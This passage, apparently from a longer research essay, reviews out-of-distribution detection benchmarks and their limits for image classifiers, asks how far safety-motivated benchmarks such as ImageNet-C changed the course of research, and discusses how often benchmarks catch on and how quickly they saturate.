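A detector can also score well by using differences unrelated to class, such as the framing or image quality of photographs from another website. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove these differences by taking 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the full ImageNet collection, whose photographs were all collected the same way. They also removed ambiguous classes by hand.

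The table compares AUROCs on their dataset with those on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different photo collection. The figures are averages over 13 networks:

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |

ASH, which alters the network's internal features before computing a score, beat the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but did slightly worse than the MSP on ImageNet-OOD. No detector beat the MSP by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD.

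Yang and colleagues also tested detectors on networks with random, untrained parameters. Such a network has learned nothing, so a sound detector should score about 50%. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred ImageNet-C images as unfamiliar and rate noisy ones as familiar. They therefore respond partly to a simple property of the pixels that is unrelated to what a network has learned.

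*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* reaches the milder conclusion that most detectors do respond to semantic shift, although strong covariate shift also affects them. The two findings are compatible, since an AUROC of 80% on ImageNet-OOD is far better than guessing, but the MSP had already reached it.

### Forty methods under equal conditions

For the second version of OpenOOD, the common set of detection tests, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, charted the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. They then ran about 40 methods under the same conditions, and tuned them on images from classes that did not appear in the final tests. They called the harder unfamiliar sets "near" and the easier ones "far". These are some of the AUROCs:

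| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

The ODIN paper had reported a better AUROC than the baseline in every comparison, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests ODIN scored below the baseline in three of the four columns. ASH was the best of the scoring methods on ImageNet and one of the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method was consistently best.

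Over seven years, new scoring formulas raised the best ImageNet result by about ten points on the far sets and two on the near ones. The gain on the far sets is a real improvement for a system that may receive completely different kinds of pictures, but the gain on the near sets is harder to interpret because they combine NINCO with SSB-hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of SSB-hard images, so even a perfect detector would get a mediocre score on that set.

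Changing the classifier's training helped more on the near sets. ASH's score rose from 78.2% to 82.2% with AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues designed for corrupted images, so work on robustness also helped detection somewhat.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which detectors were supposed to accept corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of known objects. Most methods lost more than ten points on the near sets, and the MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A detector that scores well on the standard test could therefore raise many false alarms when the weather changes, even on images the classifier still labels correctly.

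### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues think cleaner datasets and better formulas cannot solve the problem. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes. In their view, its output can indicate that an input is ambiguous or has unusual features, but neither means the input comes from another distribution.

Their first target is detectors that use features, the list of numbers a network computes just before its logits. Kimin Lee and colleagues' detector, for example, uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

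$$d(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average list for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which familiar images vary little.

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so it had not learned to do so. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

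This case is extreme because it has only three classes. An ImageNet classifier has to separate 120 breeds of dog, so it learns far more detail. To find out whether it learns enough to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on labelled features from both kinds of image and tested it on held-out images. A real detector never gets such labels, so the oracle's score estimates the best that any detector could do with those features.

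On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible method would find. But the result held across several networks. With the largest version of DINOv2, a Meta model trained on web-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than five points below a perfect score.

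Real detectors did worse than the oracle, and a second experiment suggests why. Li and colleagues reduced the features to a few main directions of variation, choosing the number that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on iNaturalist photographs. The features contain much of the information needed for detection, but an engineer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar images will appear can't tell which part of it to use.

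In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap using a different signal, the change in a network's output when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 settings, a method with access to labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without labels came close overall. Balachandran describes this as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and adds that some poor scores have a simpler cause. One detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing, because the supposedly unfamiliar class was in its training data. When that class was removed and the models were retrained, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. An audit of 24 standard dataset pairs found no sign that this mistake is common.

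### Ambiguous is not the same as unfamiliar

The second target is detectors that use the classifier's confidence, such as the MSP. An ordinary ImageNet photograph may show two known objects, so the classifier splits its probability between them and is less confident. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 60% when they compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD. A classifier can also be confident about unknown objects. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

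Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, the MSP missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. However, one of Li and colleagues' main examples of misplaced confidence, the "striped" class from Textures, is questionable evidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues had noted that its pictures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so a classifier that confidently answers "zebra" may be right.

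A language example has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs from image captions. At the same threshold, the MSP missed 95.6% of them, which is no better than guessing. But the task and the possible answers are the same in both datasets, so BART may still judge most of those pairs correctly.

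Li and colleagues also examined common remedies. Outlier Exposure improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to that class's training examples. A classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else" examples, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

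Another remedy is to model how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones. A simple example shows why this can fail even with a perfect model. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar ones come from an equally wide bell curve around 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, and its AUROC works out at about 86%. A rule that simply treats larger numbers as more suspicious gets 92%. The useful quantity is the ratio

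$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})},$$

and a model of familiar inputs supplies only the denominator. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, had already defended such ratios as a principled method. The difficulty is that someone has to decide what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Does a safety monitor need to know?

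In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should be judged only on how well it catches the classifier's errors. A hospital, for example, may need a warning when a diagnosis is likely to be wrong, whether or not the scan comes from a new distribution. In one of the paper's examples, brightening CIFAR-10 images lowers a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. The brighter images may or may not count as out-of-distribution, but the classifier's errors are easy to identify. A monitor that rejected all the brighter images would discard about four correct answers for every error. It would also miss the classifier's errors on familiar images if it accepted all of those.

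The 2016 baseline, the MSP, still performs well by this standard. When Yang and colleagues scored detectors on catching wrong answers, counting every answer on ImageNet-OOD as wrong, the MSP reached 86.9% and the maximum logit 84.1%. The maximum logit had been slightly better at detecting new classes, but only because it gave higher scores to ImageNet photographs that the classifier got wrong. That helps if the test counts every ImageNet photograph as familiar, but a safety monitor should give those photographs lower scores.

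Other groups got similar results. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested methods on many sources of error together and found that a simple softmax baseline performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that no advanced method consistently beat softmax confidence across its datasets, and that out-of-distribution detection scores did not reliably show which methods catch misclassifications.

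This answers half of Li and colleagues' argument. Flagging an ambiguous photograph from a familiar source is often useful, because the classifier is more likely to be wrong about it. But a dog that the classifier confidently labels "truck" is an error by either definition, and the MSP misses it. Testing whether monitors detect errors instead of unfamiliar inputs is fairer, but it doesn't make confident errors easier to catch.

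Checking for distribution shift can also be useful because engineers can measure how well confidence predicts errors only on data they have already labelled. That relationship may no longer hold in a new hospital, and a difference in the scans could be the first hint of this. Detecting such a difference would be most useful for a whole batch of scans, but most of these benchmarks score one image at a time.

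### Detection with names for unfamiliar things

Models like CLIP, which match images with text, offer a way around the missing half of the ratio. An engineer can give the model the names of things that are *not* among the classes. The NegLabel method scores an image by how much of its similarity falls on known names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)},$$

where $t_c$ are the known names, $\hat t_m$ are the others, and $a$ grows exponentially with the similarity between image and name. Suppose a photograph of a tropical fish has a similarity of 0.25 to "electric ray", a known class, and 0.28 to "barb", an added name. With the scaling that NegLabel uses, the second term is about 20 times the first, so the score is only 0.05 and the detector flags the fish.

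Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested this on a very hard set of images. They used 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that the original labellers had put in a class where they did not belong, and that show something outside all 1,000 classes. The photographs come from the same source as the familiar ones and had already fooled people. This table gives the share of them that detectors missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images:

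| Added names | SigLIP 2 (Google) | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None (best detector) | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each class, written by a language model | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 6.0% | 13.8% |

The last row is another oracle, since nobody has the correct names in advance. Here the model's features contain nearly all the necessary information, but the model lacks a good list of alternatives. A language model can supply part of that list, so Li and colleagues' objection to an "anything else" class is less decisive here than it was for a classifier of keyboards and porcupines.

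However, a model trained on web-scale data has probably seen many barbs, so the test now measures whether the model can tell that an object is not on a given list. This is useful for a product with a fixed set of categories, but less useful for detecting things that nobody has thought to name.

Ordinary classifiers have improved too, at least on the older tests. Using the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, a large network called EVA-02 missed 16.9% of NINCO and 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD, but 65.0% of the new set. The ImageNet-OOD result overstates EVA-02's ability, because the network had trained on the larger ImageNet collection from which Yang and colleagues took their images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a similar contrast for classifiers that work with a single kind of image. A detector built on a general-purpose "teacher" model missed about 1% of images from other domains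 but 81% of new classes within the same domain, a problem the paper calls largely unsolved.

Work on text has moved from models that classify sentences to models that generate them. *AP-OOD* (2026) tests detectors on a model that summarises news articles. Its method can use any outlier texts available during training, an idea the paper credits to Outlier Exposure.

### Where the attention went

The goal of the 2016 agenda was for models to detect when they are performing badly, but by Yang and colleagues' account, most later work focused on detecting new classes. The simple baseline was still the method to beat for detecting errors six or seven years later. Many of the papers cite safety as their motivation, but the research has produced little safety benefit for its volume.

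Detection researchers found the field's mistakes themselves, in NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and OpenOOD, which used Species, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R to show what was wrong. Without a popular baseline, they might have had no common reference point for noticing how little newer methods had added. The corrections also matter in practice, because an engineer who chose a detector from the early results could have ended up with one that catches fewer errors than the classifier's own confidence.

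The case that this attention helped safety is therefore strongest for the baseline and for gains on inputs that obviously differ from the training data. It is weak for new objects that resemble familiar ones, where people also find confident mistakes hardest to notice. Researchers could get better evidence by running a monitor alongside a deployed classifier and counting the errors the monitor caught, the correct answers it blocked and the warnings people acted on.

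## What the field was already doing: evidence on the counterfactual

The dates and contents of other work give some idea of how research would have gone without ImageNet-C or the 2016 detection baseline. If people were already running similar tests for reasons other than safety, much of the later research would probably have happened anyway.

### Corrupted inputs before ImageNet-C

Speech researchers were already testing on noisy inputs. In the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, from July 2018, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that speech recognition research gave more attention to street noise, background chatter and wind than to deliberate attacks, and that several popular datasets contained noisy test recordings. They also adapted a technique for standardising speech recordings to even out an image's local contrast, which lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C.

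In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) mention two earlier datasets of degraded images, one of handwritten digits and one of faces. They ran what they described as the first large-scale evaluation of deep networks on degraded natural images. They took 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs and varied the strength of five distortions: blur, noise, low contrast and two kinds of compression. All four networks remained fairly accurate on compressed and low-contrast images but did badly on blurred and noisy ones. At one high level of noise, average accuracy fell below 20%, though people could still easily recognise the objects. The paper came out in April 2016, two months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Dodge and Karam's motive was practical, since vision systems in phones and surveillance cameras often have to work with poor pictures.

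At least four other groups published related tests by the end of 2017. Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied blur and noise, which they expected in practical uses such as smartphone photography.

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) turned random pixels in images black or white, starting with 5% of the image and adding more until Google's commercial service returned completely different labels. With 10% noise, the top label for a teapot became "biology". Across 100 ImageNet photographs, changing the labels took an average of 14.25% noise. Their main concern was security, since someone could use noise to get a banned image past a filter, but they also worried about driverless cars in the rain. They cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" once, in a list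 of papers on the vulnerability of machine learning to attackers. They therefore knew of the safety agenda, but the citation gives little reason to think it prompted the experiment.

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), the vision scientists Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues degraded images for a different reason, to test whether neural networks are good models of human sight. They showed people each image for a fifth of a second and compared their answers with those of three networks. A small amount of noise lowered human accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1%, while the accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network, fell from 89.9% to 44.0%. The researchers released their data and hoped it would become "a new useful benchmark for the computer vision community".

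The closest precedent for ImageNet-C came from research on self-driving cars. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) released more than two million pictures of traffic signs in *CURE-TSR*, some from Belgian streets and some from a simulator. They used visual-effects software to add 12 challenging conditions, including rain, snow, haze, blur and dirt on the lens, each at five levels of severity. *Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018) describes a 2017 IEEE student competition that used the related video dataset.

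| Date | Work | Test images | Distortions | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Dodge and Karam | 10,000 ImageNet photographs | 5 types | Poor-quality cameras and compression |
| April 2017 | Hosseini and colleagues | 100 ImageNet photographs, plus faces and text | 2 types of noise | Security |
| June 2017 | Geirhos and colleagues | Photographs in 16 categories | 4 types | Comparison with human vision |
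| December 2017 | Temel and colleagues | 14 kinds of traffic sign | 12 types, 5 levels | Self-driving cars |
| July 2018 | Hendrycks and Dietterich | 50,000 ImageNet photographs | 15 types, 5 levels | A general robustness benchmark |

### What ImageNet-C added

Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C as building on earlier work. They wrote in their abstract that it "standardizes and expands the corruption robustness topic", and they discussed several of the earlier studies. They supplied ready-made files, a single summary score and a rule against training on the test corruptions, all for the dataset that most vision researchers already used.

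The earlier results were hard to combine. Dodge and Karam added noise to colour photographs, the vision scientists used a different kind of noise, and the study of Google's service used a third. Someone with a new network could not have used these papers to rank it against the others. The traffic-sign dataset did have fixed files and levels, but it was of little use to someone with a new ImageNet classifier because it covered only 14 kinds of sign and the only convolutional network its makers tested was a shallow one.

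A broad test could also reveal the limits of remedies that looked good on a narrow one. Hosseini and colleagues found that a simple noise filter restored most of Google's original labels, and suggested that the service could easily benefit from one. But a different noise-removal program made a ResNet-50 worse overall on ImageNet-C. Another remedy was "stability training", a 2016 method that trains a network to give a noisy image the same probabilities as the clean one. Its inventors had suggested that it helped with JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that every version they tried had a higher mean corruption error than the ordinary network, and that the method did not even help with unfamiliar kinds of noise.

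A month after ImageNet-C, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) released *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, which shared its focus on corruptions that a network has never encountered. They trained a network on images with scattered black and white pixels, then tested it on a different kind of noise that looks much the same to people. Its accuracy was no better than guessing. They wanted a self-driving car to recognise objects through a shower of confetti even if its training had included no confetti. The study used twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials with human volunteers, and it extended their 2017 work, so it can hardly have been a response to ImageNet-C.

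### Who started out-of-distribution detection?

Detection has a much longer history. Salehi and colleagues trace interest in anomaly detection to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that deviates markedly from the rest of its sample. Work with deep networks before 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the maximum softmax probability baseline, is more relevant here.

By December 2014, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had shown that a classifier could be confident about meaningless inputs. Nguyen and colleagues used a program that repeatedly changed images at random and kept any that raised the network's probability for some class. Within 50 rounds, it produced patterns that looked nothing like digits but that a digit classifier labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. For an ImageNet classifier, a version that favoured regular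 shapes reached a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes. Training a digit classifier to put such patterns in a separate "fooling images" class did not solve the problem, because the program could find new ones. Nguyen and colleagues presented their results as a difference between human and computer vision. The results show a worst case, since the images were optimised to fool the network, whereas the 2016 baseline dealt with inputs that nobody had designed to deceive.

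*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) tested almost the same detector as the 2016 baseline. The paper addressed open-set recognition, in which a system must label objects from known classes and reject everything else. One of its comparison methods rejected an image if the top softmax probability fell below a threshold. Bendale and Boult found that this helped but was weak, and they objected that it rejects uncertain predictions, not unknown classes. Li and colleagues made a very similar objection to out-of-distribution detectors in 2025.

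Bendale and Boult's own method, OpenMax, works on the logits. For each class, it stores the average pattern of logits over correctly classified training images. When a new image arrives, OpenMax measures how far its logits $v_i$ lie from the stored patterns of the top-scoring classes and turns each distance into a weight $\omega_i$ between 0 and 1, with lower weights for unusually large distances. It then moves part of each score to an additional "unknown" class:

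$$\hat v_i = \omega_i v_i, \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_i (1-\omega_i)\,v_i.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image gets logits of 8 for "shark", 2 for "whale" and 0 for "baseball", but its pattern is so unlike a typical shark's that the weight for "shark" is 0.4, while the other weights are 1. The score for "shark" falls to 3.2, and the 4.8 it loses goes to the unknown class. After a softmax over all four scores, the unknown class has a probability of about 0.79, so the system rejects the image. An ordinary softmax would have given "shark" a probability above 0.99.

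They tested this on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from classes that the ImageNet contest had dropped, and 15,000 of the evolved fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the softmax threshold and 9,847 more than the network alone, so the simple threshold had improved on the network by about 6,400 images.

The idea of rejecting inputs with a low top probability predates Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, which made it easier to use by adding a wider range of tests and a score that needs no threshold. But the 2015 test set was better in one respect, because its unknown classes came from ImageNet itself, as they later did in ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. Without the 2016 paper, more people might have started from that harder test.

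Salehi and colleagues write that the 2016 paper "coined" the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks co-authored their survey, so this is partly his own account of his work. The claim may well be true, and searching earlier papers for the phrase would be a simple check. The survey also calls OpenMax "concurrent" with the 2016 baseline, which is generous to the baseline because Bendale and Boult had posted their OpenMax paper in November 2015.

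Naming a topic is useful if it helps researchers find one another's work, but it can also separate them from older literature. The survey criticizes anomaly detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection for developing independently despite overlapping heavily. One of its examples is Outlier Exposure. Open-set researchers developed much the same idea and called it background modelling, and researchers in each field considered it new. This is good evidence that at least one later safety-motivated method would have existed without its inventors.

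### New photographs of familiar objects

The main rivals to ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R came from people who gave several different reasons for building them.

Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, to test whether researchers had overfitted their models to the original. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) examined the same question on a smaller dataset a month before the first ImageNet-C paper. Recht and colleagues distinguished their work from tests that add noise or artificial snow, because they wanted new images as similar to the old ones as possible. They mention safety only in their conclusion, where they write that responsible use of machine learning in cars and medicine requires reliable measurements.

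They also came close to the idea behind ImageNet-A. They noted that they could have built an even harder set from correctly labelled photographs, and suggested collecting especially hard examples for training. ImageNet-A went further by using a network to choose the photographs, but the idea of a hard set of natural images already existed.

ImageNet-Sketch was a by-product of a new training method. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) wanted networks to rely less on colour and texture and more on an object's overall shape, and they needed images to test this. They published the dataset in May 2019, about a year before ImageNet-R, which tests a similar ability on more kinds of art.

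Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* (2019) to produce test results that would predict real-world performance. They argued that vision datasets lacked experimental controls, so a model could succeed by exploiting accidental patterns, such as an object's usual background. They therefore randomized backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The abstract reports that performance fell by 40–45% compared with other benchmarks.

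The largest of these projects was *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets from practical applications. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists who already had trouble with distribution shift, including biologists who identify animals in photos from automatic cameras and pathologists who look for tumours. In the tumour dataset, a model trains on slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. In a satellite dataset, a model identified land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa.

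Koh and colleagues hoped that WILDS would focus researchers' attention and make methods easier to compare, as successful benchmarks had done for language and graphs. Hendrycks and Woodside's later theory of influence is similar, so researchers could accept this argument without being concerned about extinction. ImageNet-C also influenced WILDS. Koh and colleagues considered artificial tests like ImageNet-C useful, but worried that robustness to them might not carry over to real applications, so they offered WILDS as a complement. They also mention distribution-shift datasets from as early as 1993, which had fallen out of use partly because they were small. General interest in distribution shift is therefore decades old, but it had not produced a lasting standard test.

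### Created, brought forward, or carried along

There are three main explanations for the research that followed the safety-motivated benchmarks. The benchmarks may have created interest in the topic, made the research happen sooner and given it a standard form, or benefited from interest that was already growing for other reasons.

The first explanation is wrong for corrupted images. Several groups had published on the problem before July 2018, and the earliest of the vision papers described here came out before the safety agenda. The explanation is also wrong for rejecting unknown classes. It is more plausible for the line of research called out-of-distribution detection, because ODIN built directly on the 2016 baseline. But ODIN could have built instead on the method OpenMax was compared with, which used the same score.

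Much of the evidence fits the third explanation. Self-driving cars appear as a motive or an example in the work on traffic signs, Google's service, human vision and ImageNetV2. Medicine appears in several of the same papers and in WILDS. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network, had also made the weaknesses of classifiers a popular subject. Dodge and Karam, for instance, presented ordinary blur and noise as a more likely problem in practice than adversarial examples. Researchers had so many separate reasons to study the subject that it would almost certainly have grown without any safety-motivated benchmark.

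ImageNet-C attracted thousands of citations and became a standard test at least partly because it was convenient and broad, and used the dataset people were already competing on. Growing interest does not explain its success, since other people had offered data and even a competition. Someone else would probably have built a comparable test within a year or two, given that a similar format for traffic signs and a study with twelve distortions both appeared within eight months of its release. That estimate is a guess, though, because the 2017 groups could have built a standard ImageNet version but did not.

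The second and third explanations together therefore fit best for corruption and detection. The case for a large counterfactual effect is weaker for ImageNet-R, because ImageNet-Sketch was already available. ImageNet-A may have mattered mainly for its unusual selection method.

The difference between creating a field and bringing it forward is large. Let $N(t)$ be the number of papers a year that a topic would have attracted without the benchmark, rising from zero to a steady level $P$. If the benchmark brings this growth forward by $d$ years and changes nothing else, the total number of extra papers is

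$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[N(t+d)-N(t)\right]dt = P\,d.$$

If a benchmark brings a topic forward by one year, and the topic produces 200 papers a year, the benchmark adds 200 papers in total. If the topic would never have existed without the benchmark, the benchmark eventually adds 200 papers every year, or about 2,000 over a decade at that rate. Crediting ImageNet-C with all the research that used it assumes the second case, but the dates support something closer to the first.

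### How much credit the safety motive deserves

Even if the benchmarks made a difference, the safety motive may not have. Most of the features that made ImageNet-C popular would suit any ambitious benchmark builder, and people with many different motives can design clearly and judge well what other researchers will use. Temel and colleagues used a similar format because they cared about traffic signs, and WILDS included leaderboards and software because its creators wanted better methods for hospitals and field biologists.

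The safety motive could still matter by determining where skilled people work. If Hendrycks went into AI to reduce existential risk, as *Pragmatic AI Safety* reports, that motive deserves some credit for everything he built, including the parts that depended on skill. His work should then be compared with what someone else would have done on these problems in his place, and the earlier studies suggest that capable people were available. Dietterich's case is different because he might have done similar work with another grant.

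The safety motive may also have kept attention on less fashionable problems. In 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that many researchers used "robustness" to mean resistance to attacks, and chose to study everyday corruptions instead. But the vision scientists and the traffic-sign group had already made the same choice without stating any concern about advanced AI.

These comparisons rely on the motives stated in the papers. A fair account would also have to check who funded the rival datasets. If a funder concerned with advanced AI supported some of them, those datasets would also be partly a product of the safety effort, and a poor guide to what would have happened without it.

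### Data that could separate the explanations

A good start would be to count the papers each year that test classifiers on blurred or noisy images, rather than counting only citations. If ImageNet-C created the interest in this problem, the count should be low and flat until 2018 and then rise sharply. If it made existing interest grow sooner than it otherwise would have, the count should jump above its earlier trend, and the trend should later catch up. If it mostly benefited from existing interest, the count should rise at about the same rate as papers on related problems for which no safety-motivated group built a test, such as unusual viewpoints.

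The choice of comparison would matter a lot, because a popular benchmark can draw researchers away from neighbouring problems. If researchers had moved from viewpoints to ImageNet-C after 2018, the fall in work on viewpoints would make ImageNet-C look more influential than it was. Tracking individual researchers would help identify such moves. Someone who published on image quality in 2016 and used ImageNet-C in 2020 probably changed tests, while someone who had worked only on ordinary accuracy may have changed subjects.

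Interviews could cover what publication records miss. Researchers could ask the inventors of ODIN and Tent what they would have worked on without these benchmarks, and ask the groups that published corruption tests in 2017 whether they had planned a standard ImageNet version and dropped it when ImageNet-C came out. Even one dated draft of such an abandoned benchmark would give a better estimate of how much earlier the research happened because of ImageNet-C than any guess based on published papers.

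## Benchmark-making compared with other ways to steer research

Two people made ImageNet-C by running image-processing programs on existing photographs. If it brought research on corrupted images forward by even a year, it had a large effect for a small project. The builders' theory of influence implies that others could get similar results by building good benchmarks. Whether they could depends on how often benchmarks catch on and what else the same effort could achieve.

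### How often benchmarks catch on

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected data on 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. Among vision datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 21% appeared in as many papers as the other 79%. These figures probably make benchmarks look more widely used than they are, because the collection includes only those with at least one reported result.

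Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how unevenly researchers on one topic, such as face recognition, use the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

$$G = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}},$$

where $x_i$ is the number of times papers on the topic used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average use. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Five datasets with 56, 22, 12, 6 and 4 uses would give 0.60, which was the median across topics by 2020. Allowing for the size and age of each topic, the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. Researchers kept building new datasets, but other people used these less. More than half of all dataset use went to datasets from just twelve institutions,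 so a builder's reputation and resources probably matter as well as the design.

Datasets for other purposes show the same pattern. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The 30.9% with any documentation received 95% of the downloads. Documentation may attract users, but owners may also document a dataset because people already use it.

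*Real-World Recommender Systems for Academia* (2017) gives an example of each extreme. People downloaded MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, 140,000 times in 2014. That year the paper's team released data from a system that recommends research articles, including details of 308,146 recommendations. Over the next two and a half years, 31 researchers asked for a copy, but as far as the team knew, none published results from it.

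People who ask whether benchmarks work usually think of successes like ImageNet or MovieLens, not of datasets that never caught on. This survivorship bias makes benchmarks look cheaper than they are. To use invented numbers, if a benchmark costs $100,000 to build and one in ten catches on, each success costs $1 million once the nine failures are included. The Center for AI Safety similarly warns builders that most of their ideas will probably not be good and that they should temper their expectations.

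### How long benchmarks stay useful

A benchmark that catches on may soon stop separating good models from better ones. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record benchmark scores by shape. About 35% rose quickly to near their final level and then improved little, while 43% improved steadily.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and gave each a saturation score,

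$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and SE is the statistical uncertainty in the gap between them. A score near 1 means that the top models are almost impossible to tell apart. On a test with 10,000 questions, top scores of 90% and 88% give a saturation of about 0.82, which Akhtar and colleagues classify as high. Scores of 90% and 80% give about 0.02. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

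That count depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions. To stop the largest tests from dominating, it uses the square root of that number, so 10,000 questions count as 100. With all 10,000, a two-point gap would be far too large to attribute to chance. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their order changed little. The formula also partly guarantees another of the study's findings, that larger tests are less saturated. The finding that secret test questions do not help is based on only four benchmarks.

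Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly. The Center for AI Safety gives nearly the opposite advice, that a good benchmark should never need updating, because updates make it hard to compare scores over time. ImageNet-C has stayed fixed, so researchers can still compare a new model with AlexNet. A drawback of keeping it fixed is that its corruptions may now be familiar to models trained on web-scale data, as *LAION-C* argues.

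### Why rankings carry over, and when they may not

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks succeeded although they broke the rules of statistics. Those rules require researchers to lock test sets away, but researchers put theirs online and competed on them for years. Model rankings held up anyway. In one check, researchers built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main networks of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

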